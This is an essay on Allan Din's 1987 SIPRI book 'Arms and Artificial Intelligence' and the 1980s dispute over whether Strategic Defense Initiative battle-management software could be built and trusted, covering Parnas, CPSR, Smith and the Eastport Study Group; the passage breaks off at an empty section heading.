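# Allan M. Din's 1987 SIPRI book on artificial intelligence and the dispute over "Star Wars" software

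## The 1987 SIPRI book and the missile defence it discussed

Allan M. Din's *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) is a 229-page collection of essays on what computers, and artificial intelligence in particular, might do for weapons and arms control. Oxford University Press published it for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Much of the interest in the subject at the time came from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American research programme for a defence against nuclear ballistic missiles, nicknamed "Star Wars". Computer scientists had been arguing publicly about the software for that defence since 1985, when one of them, David Parnas, resigned from a panel that advised the programme.

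SIPRI was founded in 1966 to commemorate Sweden's 150 years of unbroken peace. In its yearbook, SIPRI (1987) described itself as an independent institute for research into peace and conflict, with an international staff and most of its funding from the Swedish Parliament. It has since returned to the subject of computers and nuclear weapons, notably in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020).

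Din was a Senior Research Fellow at SIPRI, according to a bookseller's entry for *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*. He seems to have come to computers through arms control. The bibliography on the Peace Research Institute Oslo's page about him lists two journal articles, "Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space" (1983) and "Nuclear Test Bans" (1987). He also wrote a companion paper to the book, "Strategy, security and advanced computing", for another 1987 SIPRI collection, *The Uncertain Course*. Its contributors concluded that the risk of inadvertent war was rising even as the risk of deliberate war fell.

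*Arms and Artificial Intelligence* has four parts and twelve chapters, written by Din and thirteen other contributors. SIPRI says the contributors come from six countries but does not name the countries. Part I is Din's overview, and Part II introduces artificial intelligence and its hardware. Part III covers military and strategic consequences and contains most of the material relevant to SDI, in chapters by S. Ingvar Åkersten on the US Strategic Computing Programme (chapter 5), Herbert Lin on software and systems in strategic defence (chapter 7), and Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev on artificial intelligence and disarmament (chapter 8). Part IV covers arms control, with chapters on monitoring, simulation and game theory, and ends with Din's account of ARMCO-1, a program meant to help with nuclear arms control.

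Lin had already written on the subject twice, in *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper, and in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American that December. The full text of the 1987 book is not openly available, so this account of it relies on SIPRI's summary and contents list and on a later scholarly summary.

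### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. By January 1985 the official purpose was more modest. A White House pamphlet referred to technologies "that have potential for strengthening deterrence", a phrase the SDIO's computing advisers quoted in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The research was meant to give a future President and Congress enough knowledge to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build a missile defence.

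How good the software has to be depends on which of these goals the defence is meant to achieve. A defence could let many missiles through and still make Soviet planners doubt their attack, but to make missiles useless it would have to stop almost all of them.

The SDIO's plan by 1987 had three phases, and only the third aimed to eliminate the missile threat. The first, proposed for the later 1990s, called for hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets that would destroy missiles by hitting them, backed by thousands of ground-based interceptors. Lasers and particle beams would come later, if they proved feasible. At Congress's request, its technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment evaluated the plan in *SDI* (1988). They thought that, on optimistic assumptions, the first phase might stop between a few attacking warheads and "a modest fraction" of them. Jon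 Jacky, a critic of the programme at the time, records in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the system.

### One attack, step by step

Battle management is the computing that would have coordinated separate satellites, radars and rockets as a single defence. The time available for it depended on the missile's stage of flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the two official studies divided that time as follows.

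| Phase | What happens | Office of Technology Assessment | Eastport Study Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | Rockets lift the payload towards space | Tens to hundreds of seconds | Several minutes |
| Post-boost | An upper stage releases warheads and decoys, each on its own path | Tens of seconds to tens of minutes | No separate figure |
| Mid-course | Warheads and decoys coast through space | About 20 minutes | 20 to 30 minutes |
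| Terminal | Warheads fall through the atmosphere | 30 to 60 seconds | As little as 40 seconds |

Missiles fired from submarines have a shorter mid-course phase, or hardly any. The phases would also overlap, since with a thousand missiles in the air, some would still be climbing while others had already released their warheads.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a hypothetical attack on a second-phase system. Infrared telescopes on high satellites first pick up the hot exhaust of rising missiles. In a simplified version, each detector sweeps across the Soviet Union region by region and records any radiation source above a set threshold. If a source appears in the same region on three consecutive sweeps, the computer flags a launch. Other programs count the launches, locate the sites and identify the type of missile. One illustrative firing rule would allow little deliberation.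 If three missiles had gone up within a minute, the detection of a fourth would set off the first interceptors.

Tracking comes next and is harder than spotting. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to reach a point 2,000 kilometres away, and in that time a warhead moves 1,750 kilometres. So the computer has to keep a "track file" for each object, recording its position, velocity and acceleration over time, and aim at where the object will be. Even a laser requires some prediction, because although its beam covers the distance almost at once, processing the sensor data and giving the order might take five to ten seconds, long enough for the target to travel as much as 70 kilometres.

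The number of files also grows. Each missile becomes one upper stage, which releases perhaps ten warheads and many more decoys, and each of these needs its own file. When an object passes from one satellite's view into another's, the computers must recognise it as the same object.

Then the defence has to tell warheads from decoys. One to two thousand missiles could release hundreds of thousands of decoys, which might look almost exactly like warheads to infrared sensors and radar. Engineers suggested that sensors could measure how far the upper stage recoiled as it released each object, since a heavy warhead pushes back harder than a light balloon. Sensors might also watch objects pass through a cloud of dust, or the defence might fire a beam of particles at them and measure the radiation that came back. Light decoys slow down and burn up in the atmosphere, leaving the warheads, but by then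 the defence has a minute or less left.

Assigning weapons means determining which interceptors can reach which targets and matching them, preferably without sending two after the same warhead. The Eastport Study Group calculated that a weapon satellite with a range of 2,000 kilometres would cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all Soviet missiles were launched from one place, only 2.5 per cent of the orbiting force could fire at them during boost. Spreading the launch sites over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres raised the share to about 10 per cent. The programs would therefore be allocating a small and constantly changing set of weapons.

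The last step is kill assessment, which means deciding what an interceptor has destroyed and taking it off the target list. After a mistake, the defence either wastes a second shot on wreckage or leaves a live warhead with no weapon assigned to it. Ideally, the system passes the track files of surviving targets to the next phase of the defence, so that ground radars need not start from nothing. Meanwhile, the system might also have to defend its own satellites and route messages around the ones it had lost.

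### Automation and the size of the program

Planners turned to automation because people could not make every firing decision in the time available. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack with fast-burning missiles might leave less than 60 seconds to detect the first ones, track them, aim and fire. In mid-course the computers might have to account for a million objects. A human commander could put the system on alert, and might authorise the first release of weapons, order a switch to back-up procedures, or choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase. But nobody could approve hundreds or thousands of interceptors one by one within minutes. Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, was a partial precedent, since it also fires automatically at its highest alert and has to answer some threats within 15 seconds.

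The Eastport Study Group gave people a larger role. It held that human intervention was necessary to control strategic forces, though a purely defensive force might need less of it, and that SDI's sensors could give leaders more time to decide by warning them earlier. The claim about warning is reasonable, but earlier warning does little for the first minute of the boost phase, when interceptors would have to launch almost immediately to be useful.

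Software had to carry out all these steps, and estimates of its size varied widely. In 1983 a Pentagon study team under James Fletcher estimated 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later raised that figure above 40 million, according to Adams's 1990 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. The journal Science reported in April 1985 that the defence would need as many as 100 million lines, all free of errors. The essay *Star Wars*, on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, takes that passage as its starting point.

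The Office of Technology Assessment reported that current estimates for battle management software ran from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. The bigger military systems of the day had up to 3 million lines of code, so by that measure the range would be 6 to 90 million lines, which includes nearly all the other figures. Barry Boehm, who devised the most widely used method of estimating software costs, told the agency that the estimates he knew of could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

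These numbers are unreliable. They differ mostly because nobody had yet written down exactly what the software had to do. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a short program can be harder to write than a long one.

### What planners hoped for from artificial intelligence

Applied artificial intelligence in the 1980s largely meant expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Much of the work described above does not obviously need one. Predicting an orbit is a physics problem, and matching interceptors to targets is a large allocation problem. But the Office of Technology Assessment's list of functions also includes estimating the attacker's tactics and choosing a strategy and a battle plan, which sound more like a staff officer's job. An expert system that applied an officer's rules was a tempting substitute if no officer had time to do this work.

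The idea had official backing. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, a Pentagon advisory task force under Joshua Lederberg put battle assessment and battle management among the uses of advanced computing with the highest military value. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* said that SDI pushed battle management "as far as you can push it", and named artificial intelligence among the technologies involved. Gozzo (1985), then a captain in the US Air Force, wrote a thesis on the subject, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management*. These sources show that there was interest in the idea, but not that anyone had a program that could do the job.

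Money for military artificial intelligence came largely from the Strategic Computing Programme, the subject of Åkersten's chapter, rather than from SDI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-term research office, ran the programme alongside SDI from 1983 to 1993, at a cost of about a billion dollars. Its three showpieces were an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. John Alic, reviewing a history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology (*Computer technology*, 2003), writes that its goals changed repeatedly and that after about 1990 it became part of a government drive for supercomputers and networks. He thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, though it finished a long way from machine intelligence.

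### Strategic stability

SIPRI was interested in strategic stability as well as whether the machinery would work. Strategic stability between nuclear powers can mean crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first when war looks close, or arms race stability, in which neither side feels driven to build more weapons in response to the other's.

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if the United States and the Soviet Union had comparable missile defences in orbit, each could have a strong incentive to strike first at the other's satellites. Computers defending against space-based beam weapons might have to respond within seconds, and the critical part of the battle could be over before any human knew it had begun.

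The agency's analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would keep its old missiles and add 100 fast-burning ones a year after 2000. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the defence, about 6,000 warheads would get past the orbiting interceptors into mid-course. Building more missiles would thus have been an obvious and workable response to SDI.

The SDIO drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that a defence far short of perfect would still strengthen deterrence, because Soviet planners could no longer be confident of destroying the targets they chose. It also thought the Soviet Union might agree to cut its missiles once it saw that adding more was futile. That argument holds only if both governments can roughly judge the defence's performance in advance, and the computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone could do so for the software.

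## The case that the software could not be trusted

David Parnas believed that nobody could judge the software in advance, and he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military. He was a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen cleared to see military secrets, and he had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since the early 1970s. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with Peace Magazine, Parnas (1987) recalled that he had begun rewriting the navigation and weapon delivery software of a fighter jet in 1978.

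In May 1985 the SDIO asked Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which was to identify the computing problems that stood in the way of a missile defence. The panel had ten members, each paid $1,000 a day. Parnas spent two weeks writing papers on those problems, concluded that the panel would not solve them, and resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit. Charles Seitz, a fellow panel member from Caltech, told the newspaper that he was undecided about whether the system was feasible.

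In his resignation letter, quoted in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), Parnas wrote of the panel's first sittings, "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He sent eight short essays with the letter. Two scientific magazines printed them in full later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The first four explain why software is unreliable and why better methods of writing it would not be enough for SDI. The next three reject artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof as solutions. The last attacks an argument Parnas had heard from colleagues, that SDI's research deserved funding even if the defence could never be built.

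### Why testing a sample is not enough

The argument starts from the premise that engineers can infer less from testing software than from testing most other things they build. If a bridge safely carries 10 tonnes and then 20, they have good reason to expect that it will carry 15, because continuous mathematics describes the bridge and small changes in load produce small changes in its behaviour. In software, changing one digit of the input can send a program down a different route, into instructions that no earlier test has reached.

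Older digital machines had so few possible states that engineers could test every one. Computer chips have a great many, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits, so engineers can test each circuit design thoroughly and rely on the repetition. Programs have very little repetition and more states than the non-repeating parts of any chip. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and would not disappear with better technology.

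The essays do not calculate how long complete testing would take. Grey (1987), in *Making SDI Software Reliable Through Fault-Tolerant Techniques*, an article for the trade magazine Defense Electronics, supplied a figure for something much smaller than SDI. Simple guidance and navigation software, it reported, has about 10^18 paths, a path being one route through all the program's branches. At a million tests a second, the sum is:

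- 10^18 paths ÷ 10^6 tests per second = 10^12 seconds
- 10^12 seconds ÷ about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year = about 31,700 years

(A summary of the article on a Stanford website gives over 330,000 years, which is ten times too long.)

Even a small program can have too many paths to test. Sixty yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 2^60 paths, slightly more than 10^18. A computer a million times faster could run them all in about two weeks, but 20 more decisions would make the wait as long as before. Running each path once would also miss any error that appears only with particular data.

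This arithmetic is not by itself a case against SDI, because it applies equally to programs that people use every day. Parnas answered that programming is a trial and error craft. Companies release a program when the rate at which they find new errors has dropped to a level that managers will accept, and users then learn to work around the remaining ones. People come to trust software by using it, and the rest of his argument is that nobody could build up that trust in SDI.

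### An unknown battle, with no rehearsal

Programs that aim weapons have to make assumptions about the target, which affect how they recognise a missile, how often they take measurements, and how they filter out noise. The Soviet Union would determine many of the facts about SDI's targets, and could change some of them on the day of the attack. Parnas therefore expected "subtle but fatal errors".

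The designers could not know the state of their own system either, because the enemy would be attacking it. Engineers knew how to write software that keeps working when some equipment fails, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions: engineers can tell from experience which failures are likely, failures are rare and independent of one another, the system has spare capacity, and a missed deadline does no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during an attack on the defence. The enemy would choose which satellites to destroy and might destroy many together, just when the computers faced their heaviest load and tightest deadlines. Programmers usually guard against missed deadlines by working out a schedule for the worst case beforehand, but nobody could say what SDI's worst case was.

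Realistic testing might have exposed some of these problems. Crews test even minor changes to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flight, in conditions close to battle, and faults still turn up in combat. No equivalent test existed for a mass nuclear attack. Simulations help, but Borning (1987) pointed out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the worst trouble comes from circumstances the designers did not think to simulate.

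Borning uses the first space shuttle launch to show how a fault can survive great care. The shuttle had four main computers running identical software and a backup computer running different software. When programmers corrected an earlier timing fault, they created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when someone switched the system on. This new fault, which existed only because the designers had added extra computers for safety, delayed the launch at the last minute.

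A missile defence has to work when the missiles arrive, whereas a shuttle launch can be postponed. Parnas argued that software became reliable through repairs in the field, and that an attack would be over too soon for any. He knew that the Navy had flown programmers to ships by helicopter, and he had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Hurried repairs are also risky. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of corrections introduce a new error.

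Parnas concluded that the software might conceivably work the first time, but that nobody would have good reason to count on it beforehand. In a short later paper, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), he argued that if the United States could not trust the defence, it could not give up deterrence, and Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons was out of reach.

The argument is very strong against that goal. It is weaker against a defence meant only to make Soviet planners doubt their attack, because even if Americans could not trust the software to work, the planners could not be sure it would fail. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Computing for SDI*, a draft reply to Parnas from July 1985, that a deterrent effect did not require perfection.

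In the essays Parnas called realistic testing impossible. Engineers could have tested a single interceptor, or a sensor watching a practice launch, but not the whole system against a thousand missiles and an enemy trying to break it. Before a Senate subcommittee in December he referred to "very limited opportunities for realistic testing", a milder wording that is easier to defend (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, New York Times). He also told the senators that his criticisms covered decentralised designs as well as centralised ones, which mattered because the SDIO's advisers were by then recommending decentralisation.

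### Whether better engineering could help

Parnas had spent years promoting better ways to write software. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of an existing real-time program to prove that academic methods worked. They expected it to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985.

The project showed that programmers could write complete requirements for military software, divide it into separate modules, and specify each module precisely before coding began. But they could do this well only when they had built something similar. Even a module to hide the details of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program proved unexpectedly hard to design, because nobody had made one. Nobody had past experience with SDI battle management software either. Parnas wrote that he could not build it even with all the resources he wanted, and that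 he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

This is partly an argument from authority, and Parnas did not apologize for it ("I am not a modest man"). The Navy project is still relevant evidence, because its engineers ran years late even though they had a working program to copy and a known aircraft to put it in.

### Artificial intelligence

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first was the use of computers to solve any problem that previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it relied on ordinary science and engineering, applied to one problem at a time, and offered no general technique that SDI could use.

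The other meaning of artificial intelligence was rule-based programming, the method behind expert systems. Parnas considered this dangerous because the rules people give when asked how they solve a problem are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not cover, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to predict. Everyone who praised expert systems to him cited the same success, a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers. He had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain.

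He also asked where SDI would find its experts, since nobody could reliably look at objects coasting through space and pick out the warheads.

That last objection is somewhat weaker now, because most artificial intelligence learns from examples instead of rules taken from specialists, and can pick up distinctions that no person knows how to make. But it would still need the examples, and nobody would have recordings of decoys that the Soviet Union had kept hidden until an attack. Learned programs are also hard to predict, which was his main complaint about the rule-based ones.

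### Automatic programming

In automatic programming, a person writes down what the software should do and a computer produces the program. Parnas had heard automatic programming promised throughout his career. The oldest paper he knew on it, written by Saul Gorn in the 1940s, described a machine that would punch the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. By 1985 nobody would have called that automatic programming. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time.

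He expected little from further research, which turned out to be wrong. Language models now write working programs from requests in ordinary English, and test and correct them. This removes much of the labour that made a 10-million-line program look daunting in 1985.

Parnas's second objection has held up better. People make mistakes in specifications as well as in programs, and for SDI they lacked the information to write a specification that anyone could trust. A language model asked to "shoot down the warheads and ignore the decoys" would need a description of the decoys. It could guess, or it could write a program to handle many possibilities, which would be useful, but the people relying on it would not know whether the real attack was one of those possibilities.

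### Program verification

Program verification is mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification. It appeals for the obvious reason that a proof covers every case at once, including the 10^18 paths that testers cannot reach. Parnas gave several reasons why it would not rescue SDI:

- The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, which performed neat mathematical tasks.
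- Long proofs contain errors too, especially when nobody but the author reads them.
- The most practical methods worked for programs that do one thing at a time, whereas SDI would have many computers working at once.
- In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.
- There was no specification to prove anything against.

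Progress since then has dealt with much of the first two. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for whole compilers and operating system kernels, and AI systems can now write proofs for a computer to check, so people no longer have to check long proofs themselves. Methods for parallel programs have also improved. McCarthy's 1985 draft argued that no law of computer science limited the size of program that people could verify, and later work has largely proved him right.

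Better proofs do not supply the missing specification. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote decades later, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, the most damaging errors arise before there is a program to verify. Borning thought the same in 1987 and called specification the hardest problem in building software for complex tasks.

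### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Parnas was the best-known critic, but Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was active before him. It began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, for staff worried about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont, who traced its history through archives and interviews, report that its co-founder Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE, a military air defence system. The group modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors drew on their expertise to campaign against nuclear war. CPSR peaked at 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members in 1988–89.

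CPSR's work on SDI was mostly public education. It circulated Parnas's essays, published a newsletter, trained speakers, and toured the country with a slide show about the risks of computers in war. Like Parnas, it argued that the system would be too complex to trust and impossible to test, and it added that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it. Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman had already criticised the Strategic Computing Programme in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They argued that artificial intelligence, like all computing, could behave inappropriately in situations its designers had not anticipated, and that nobody should use it for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

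Jon Jacky brought the subject to general readers with "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute," published in The Atlantic in June 1985, the month Parnas resigned. Jacky believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. That autumn he reported for CPSR's newsletter on a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about SDI computing. In 1987 he contributed a chapter on the Strategic Computing Programme to *Computers in Battle*, a book co-edited by CPSR's executive director, Gary Chapman. Part of the chapter discusses the awkward position of computer scientists whose generous sponsor, DARPA, now wanted weapons from them.

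### Smith and the rising moon

CPSR's most original argument came from Smith, its first president. He wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) for a physicians' congress in Budapest that opened on the day Parnas resigned. The paper begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles approaching. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not thought of.

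Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented this. Designers first form a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the computer will deal with. They then write a specification and a program, both in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification will too, and a program can satisfy it perfectly and still report an attack. Smith wanted his colleagues to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

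He used a program that splits a number C into two factors to show how easily a specification goes wrong. Suppose the specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a provably correct program could return 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program could return −1 and −14. Both answers satisfy the specification, but neither is what the programmer wanted. Anyone can see and correct the mistake here, but with SDI, a wrong answer might first appear during a nuclear attack.

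Simulation does not solve the problem, because programmers build the simulated attack from the same sort of model. It can reveal that the program mishandles something they thought of, but not that they left something out, such as the moon.

Smith knew that his argument applies to every program, including those that help land airliners, because every program depends on an incomplete model. Other programs can still be relied on because people use them, notice where the model differs from the world, and make changes. In 1960, for example, the designers learned about the moon from a false alarm that people had time to catch. Smith's argument therefore counts specifically against SDI only when combined with Parnas's premises about testing and time.

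Smith did not think putting a person in charge would be enough either. People also reason from incomplete models, and someone with a few seconds to decide would have little chance to notice what was missing. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down.

Borning extended the reasoning to the existing American and Soviet nuclear command systems. As far as the public knew, nobody had ever tested them together with both sides on high alert, and nobody could do so safely. He argued that there was considerable doubt about whether such systems could be reliable enough, though he did not claim to prove that they would fail. The extension is fair, but it makes the argument less useful for choosing between SDI and deterrence, because deterrence also depended on computers that nobody could fully test.

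### Where the critics' politics came in

CPSR's members disagreed about how strictly to keep to technical arguments. Suchman often led internal discussions about whether to say that a weapon was wrong or only that it would not work. Smith favoured technical arguments, and the group mostly relied on them in public. They gave the group authority and attracted allies who did not share its politics, including Parnas, but they would no longer apply if the technical problems were solved.

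CPSR also objected to SDI on moral grounds. Its founding statement deplored the use of its members' skills for weapons that added less to security than to "our common peril". The group wanted to limit military funding of SDI and to stop military priorities from directing computer science, and even perfectly reliable software would not have met either concern. Steve Berlin of its Boston chapter also complained that the administration had conceived SDI without consulting Congress or its own advisers on arms control and foreign policy. The group's papers, listed in the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records*, include folders labelled "Why communications systems are not like SDI" and "Why I won't work on SDI".

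Parnas kept politics out of his 1985 argument, writing that he had never objected to defence work in general and that his conclusions came from the characteristics of this project. In his eighth essay he asked whether it was honest to take public money for a system that scientists knew they could not build, but he left the question open and attacked how the Pentagon chose its research. He wrote that the people who awarded the money were seldom successful researchers or experienced system builders. He added that nobody on his own panel had built battle management software, and that every member stood to gain if SDI continued.

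By his 1987 interview, Parnas was also arguing that SDI was dangerous because developing it would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He was surprised that the US military had not cancelled his contracts, but he wanted no more of them. He would still consider work that made smaller countries more secure. None of these views is a premise of the 1985 essays, and a firm believer in nuclear deterrence could have accepted the essays in full.

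## The case that dependable software could be built

The panel, the Eastport Study Group, continued after Parnas resigned. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired it, and it met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. In its report that December, the group concluded that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software within several years, though it called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem".

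The panel accepted much of what Parnas had said. It assumed that any program of this size would contain errors, expected no breakthrough to remove them, and did not think that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification would be enough. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the members in August, wrote about them in Neumann's online digest, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985). He reported that they agreed existing methods could not produce the software the Fletcher team had outlined in 1983, but had not yet ruled out changing the problem into one they could solve.

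### Weapons first, software afterwards

Contractors had studied possible designs for the SDIO earlier that year. The panel's main complaint was that those whose work it saw had chosen the sensors and weapons first and meant to add the software later. The panel called this the "applique approach", a phrase from the Fletcher report. The contractors expected battle management to account for less than 5 per cent of the total cost, so it had little influence on their designs. The panel judged most of the designs infeasible because they demanded excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

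Because software was so cheap compared with satellites, designers would be tempted to save a few satellites by writing a cleverer program. The panel feared that this would produce a cheaper defence that did not work. It advised the SDIO instead to buy extra satellites and computing power wherever doing so would keep the program simple.

The contractors had followed the Fletcher report's idealised model, in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to it, including a shared file that tracked every object. The panel thought a missile defence could manage without this. A bank has to keep consistent records because one lost transaction makes the later balances wrong, but a weapon satellite that loses its records can rebuild them from the next sensor readings.

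The panel proposed replacing one central program with a hierarchy like an army's chain of command. Satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another would form a battle group, which could fight on its own. They might exchange detailed measurements about every 10 milliseconds and send a summary to a higher level, which would update its picture about once a second. The slower updates would be acceptable because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, and a satellite choosing its next shot has no immediate need for information about distant events.

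Satellites that choose targets independently may fire at the same missile. The panel simulated a boost phase in which each weapon satellite chose targets using only its own sensors. The satellites needed about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated force to destroy the same number of missiles. If that is right, coordinating the satellites would have required some of the most difficult software but saved only a modest number of shots. But the result was preliminary and covered only the boost phase. The panel still wanted coordination in mid-course, to stop too many warheads from converging on one area, and it admitted that this part would be difficult to test except by simulation.

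### Testing one unit and inferring the rest

The panel also offered loose coordination as its answer on testing. If each battle group can fight alone, engineers can test the groups separately and add up the results. The panel pointed out that planners already judge nuclear missiles this way. Nobody has ever launched the whole force, but if a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to do so in a war. They can do this because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel also wanted different companies to write software for different groups, so that the groups would be less likely to share a mistake.

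Parnas replied in a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985, which a CPSR member described in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), another online digest. Richard Lipton, a panel member and former student of Parnas, proposed having no central battle management. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from the others as advice. He said that even the KGB could write the software for one platform. Parnas answered that a collection of platforms is still a system, and that the problem was hard enough that the platforms would have to share all the information they could gather. He also argued that the usual case for several layers of defence assumes that the layers fail independently, which nobody had shown and which was probably false.

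A calculation shows why independence matters. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 strategic warheads at the time. Suppose that each of three layers stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the warheads get through, or 72. If the trick that gets warheads past the first layer also works on the other two, 20 per cent get through, or 1,800. Engineers who tested each layer separately could measure 80 per cent in both cases.

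Using different software in each group might not prevent shared failures either. The panel knew this and asked for larger experiments on whether separate programmers make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published one in January 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Each version was very reliable over a million tests, but several versions failed on the same test much more often than if their errors had been independent. Varied software would still have helped SDI, but less than the panel's reasoning suggests.

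The panel also noted that complex programs can run perfectly under light loads and fail under heavy ones. Adams gives the example of a worldwide military command network that passed messages satisfactorily in routine use but slowed drastically in an exercise when more regional centres joined it. The panel left open how far designers should plan for attacks on the defence itself, because it considered that question beyond its expertise.

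### The debate at MIT

The two sides had already met that autumn at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the debate that Jacky covered for CPSR's newsletter. Michael Dertouzos of MIT moderated. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that nobody could meet the computing requirements, and Cohen and Charles Seitz argued that engineers could. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, built a course for computing students around a video of the event.

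Parnas repeated his argument about trust and suggested that people should be able to trust the software as much as they trust their car to start when they turn the key. Weizenbaum argued that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications they could not know in advance, according to Bowyer's *Video Review*. Seitz described the hierarchical design and said that feasibility depended much more on the choice of design than on programming technique. Cohen mentioned the space shuttle as another system that needed large and complex software. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but the President could not ring Moscow to delay a nuclear war.

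Bowyer summarised the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thought Parnas had won. That summary may be fair to Seitz's speech, but it is unfair to the panel's written report, which explained how to test the system. The weakness in that explanation is that it assumes the units would fail independently.

### McCarthy and the telephone network

Supporters of SDI often compared it with the telephone network. In a letter dated 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that AT&T's program for electronic switching had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes. His estimates for SDI were 6 to 10 million instructions and 4,500 interconnections. He wrote that the telephone program had worked from the moment AT&T switched it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle".

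The comparison with the telephone network shows that organisations can build very large programs, but that network could fail without much harm. A contributor to the Arms-Discussion Digest repeated stories from a friend who had worked on the system at Bell, in which a fault could cut off 25,000 calls. Callers redialled, and by then a backup was usually running. Bowyer adds that although both systems have to respond in real time, nobody is trying to fool the telephone network or choosing the conditions in which it has to start working.

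McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985) returns to the better argument from his draft reply, that computer science sets no limit on the size of a reliable program. One critic, Anthony Ralston, had told *Science* that there was no prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. Parnas had not claimed such a limit. He replied in Neumann's forum that his own position was "much weaker and safer", namely that nobody could be sure the programmers had removed the errors.

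### Simulated attacks and human control

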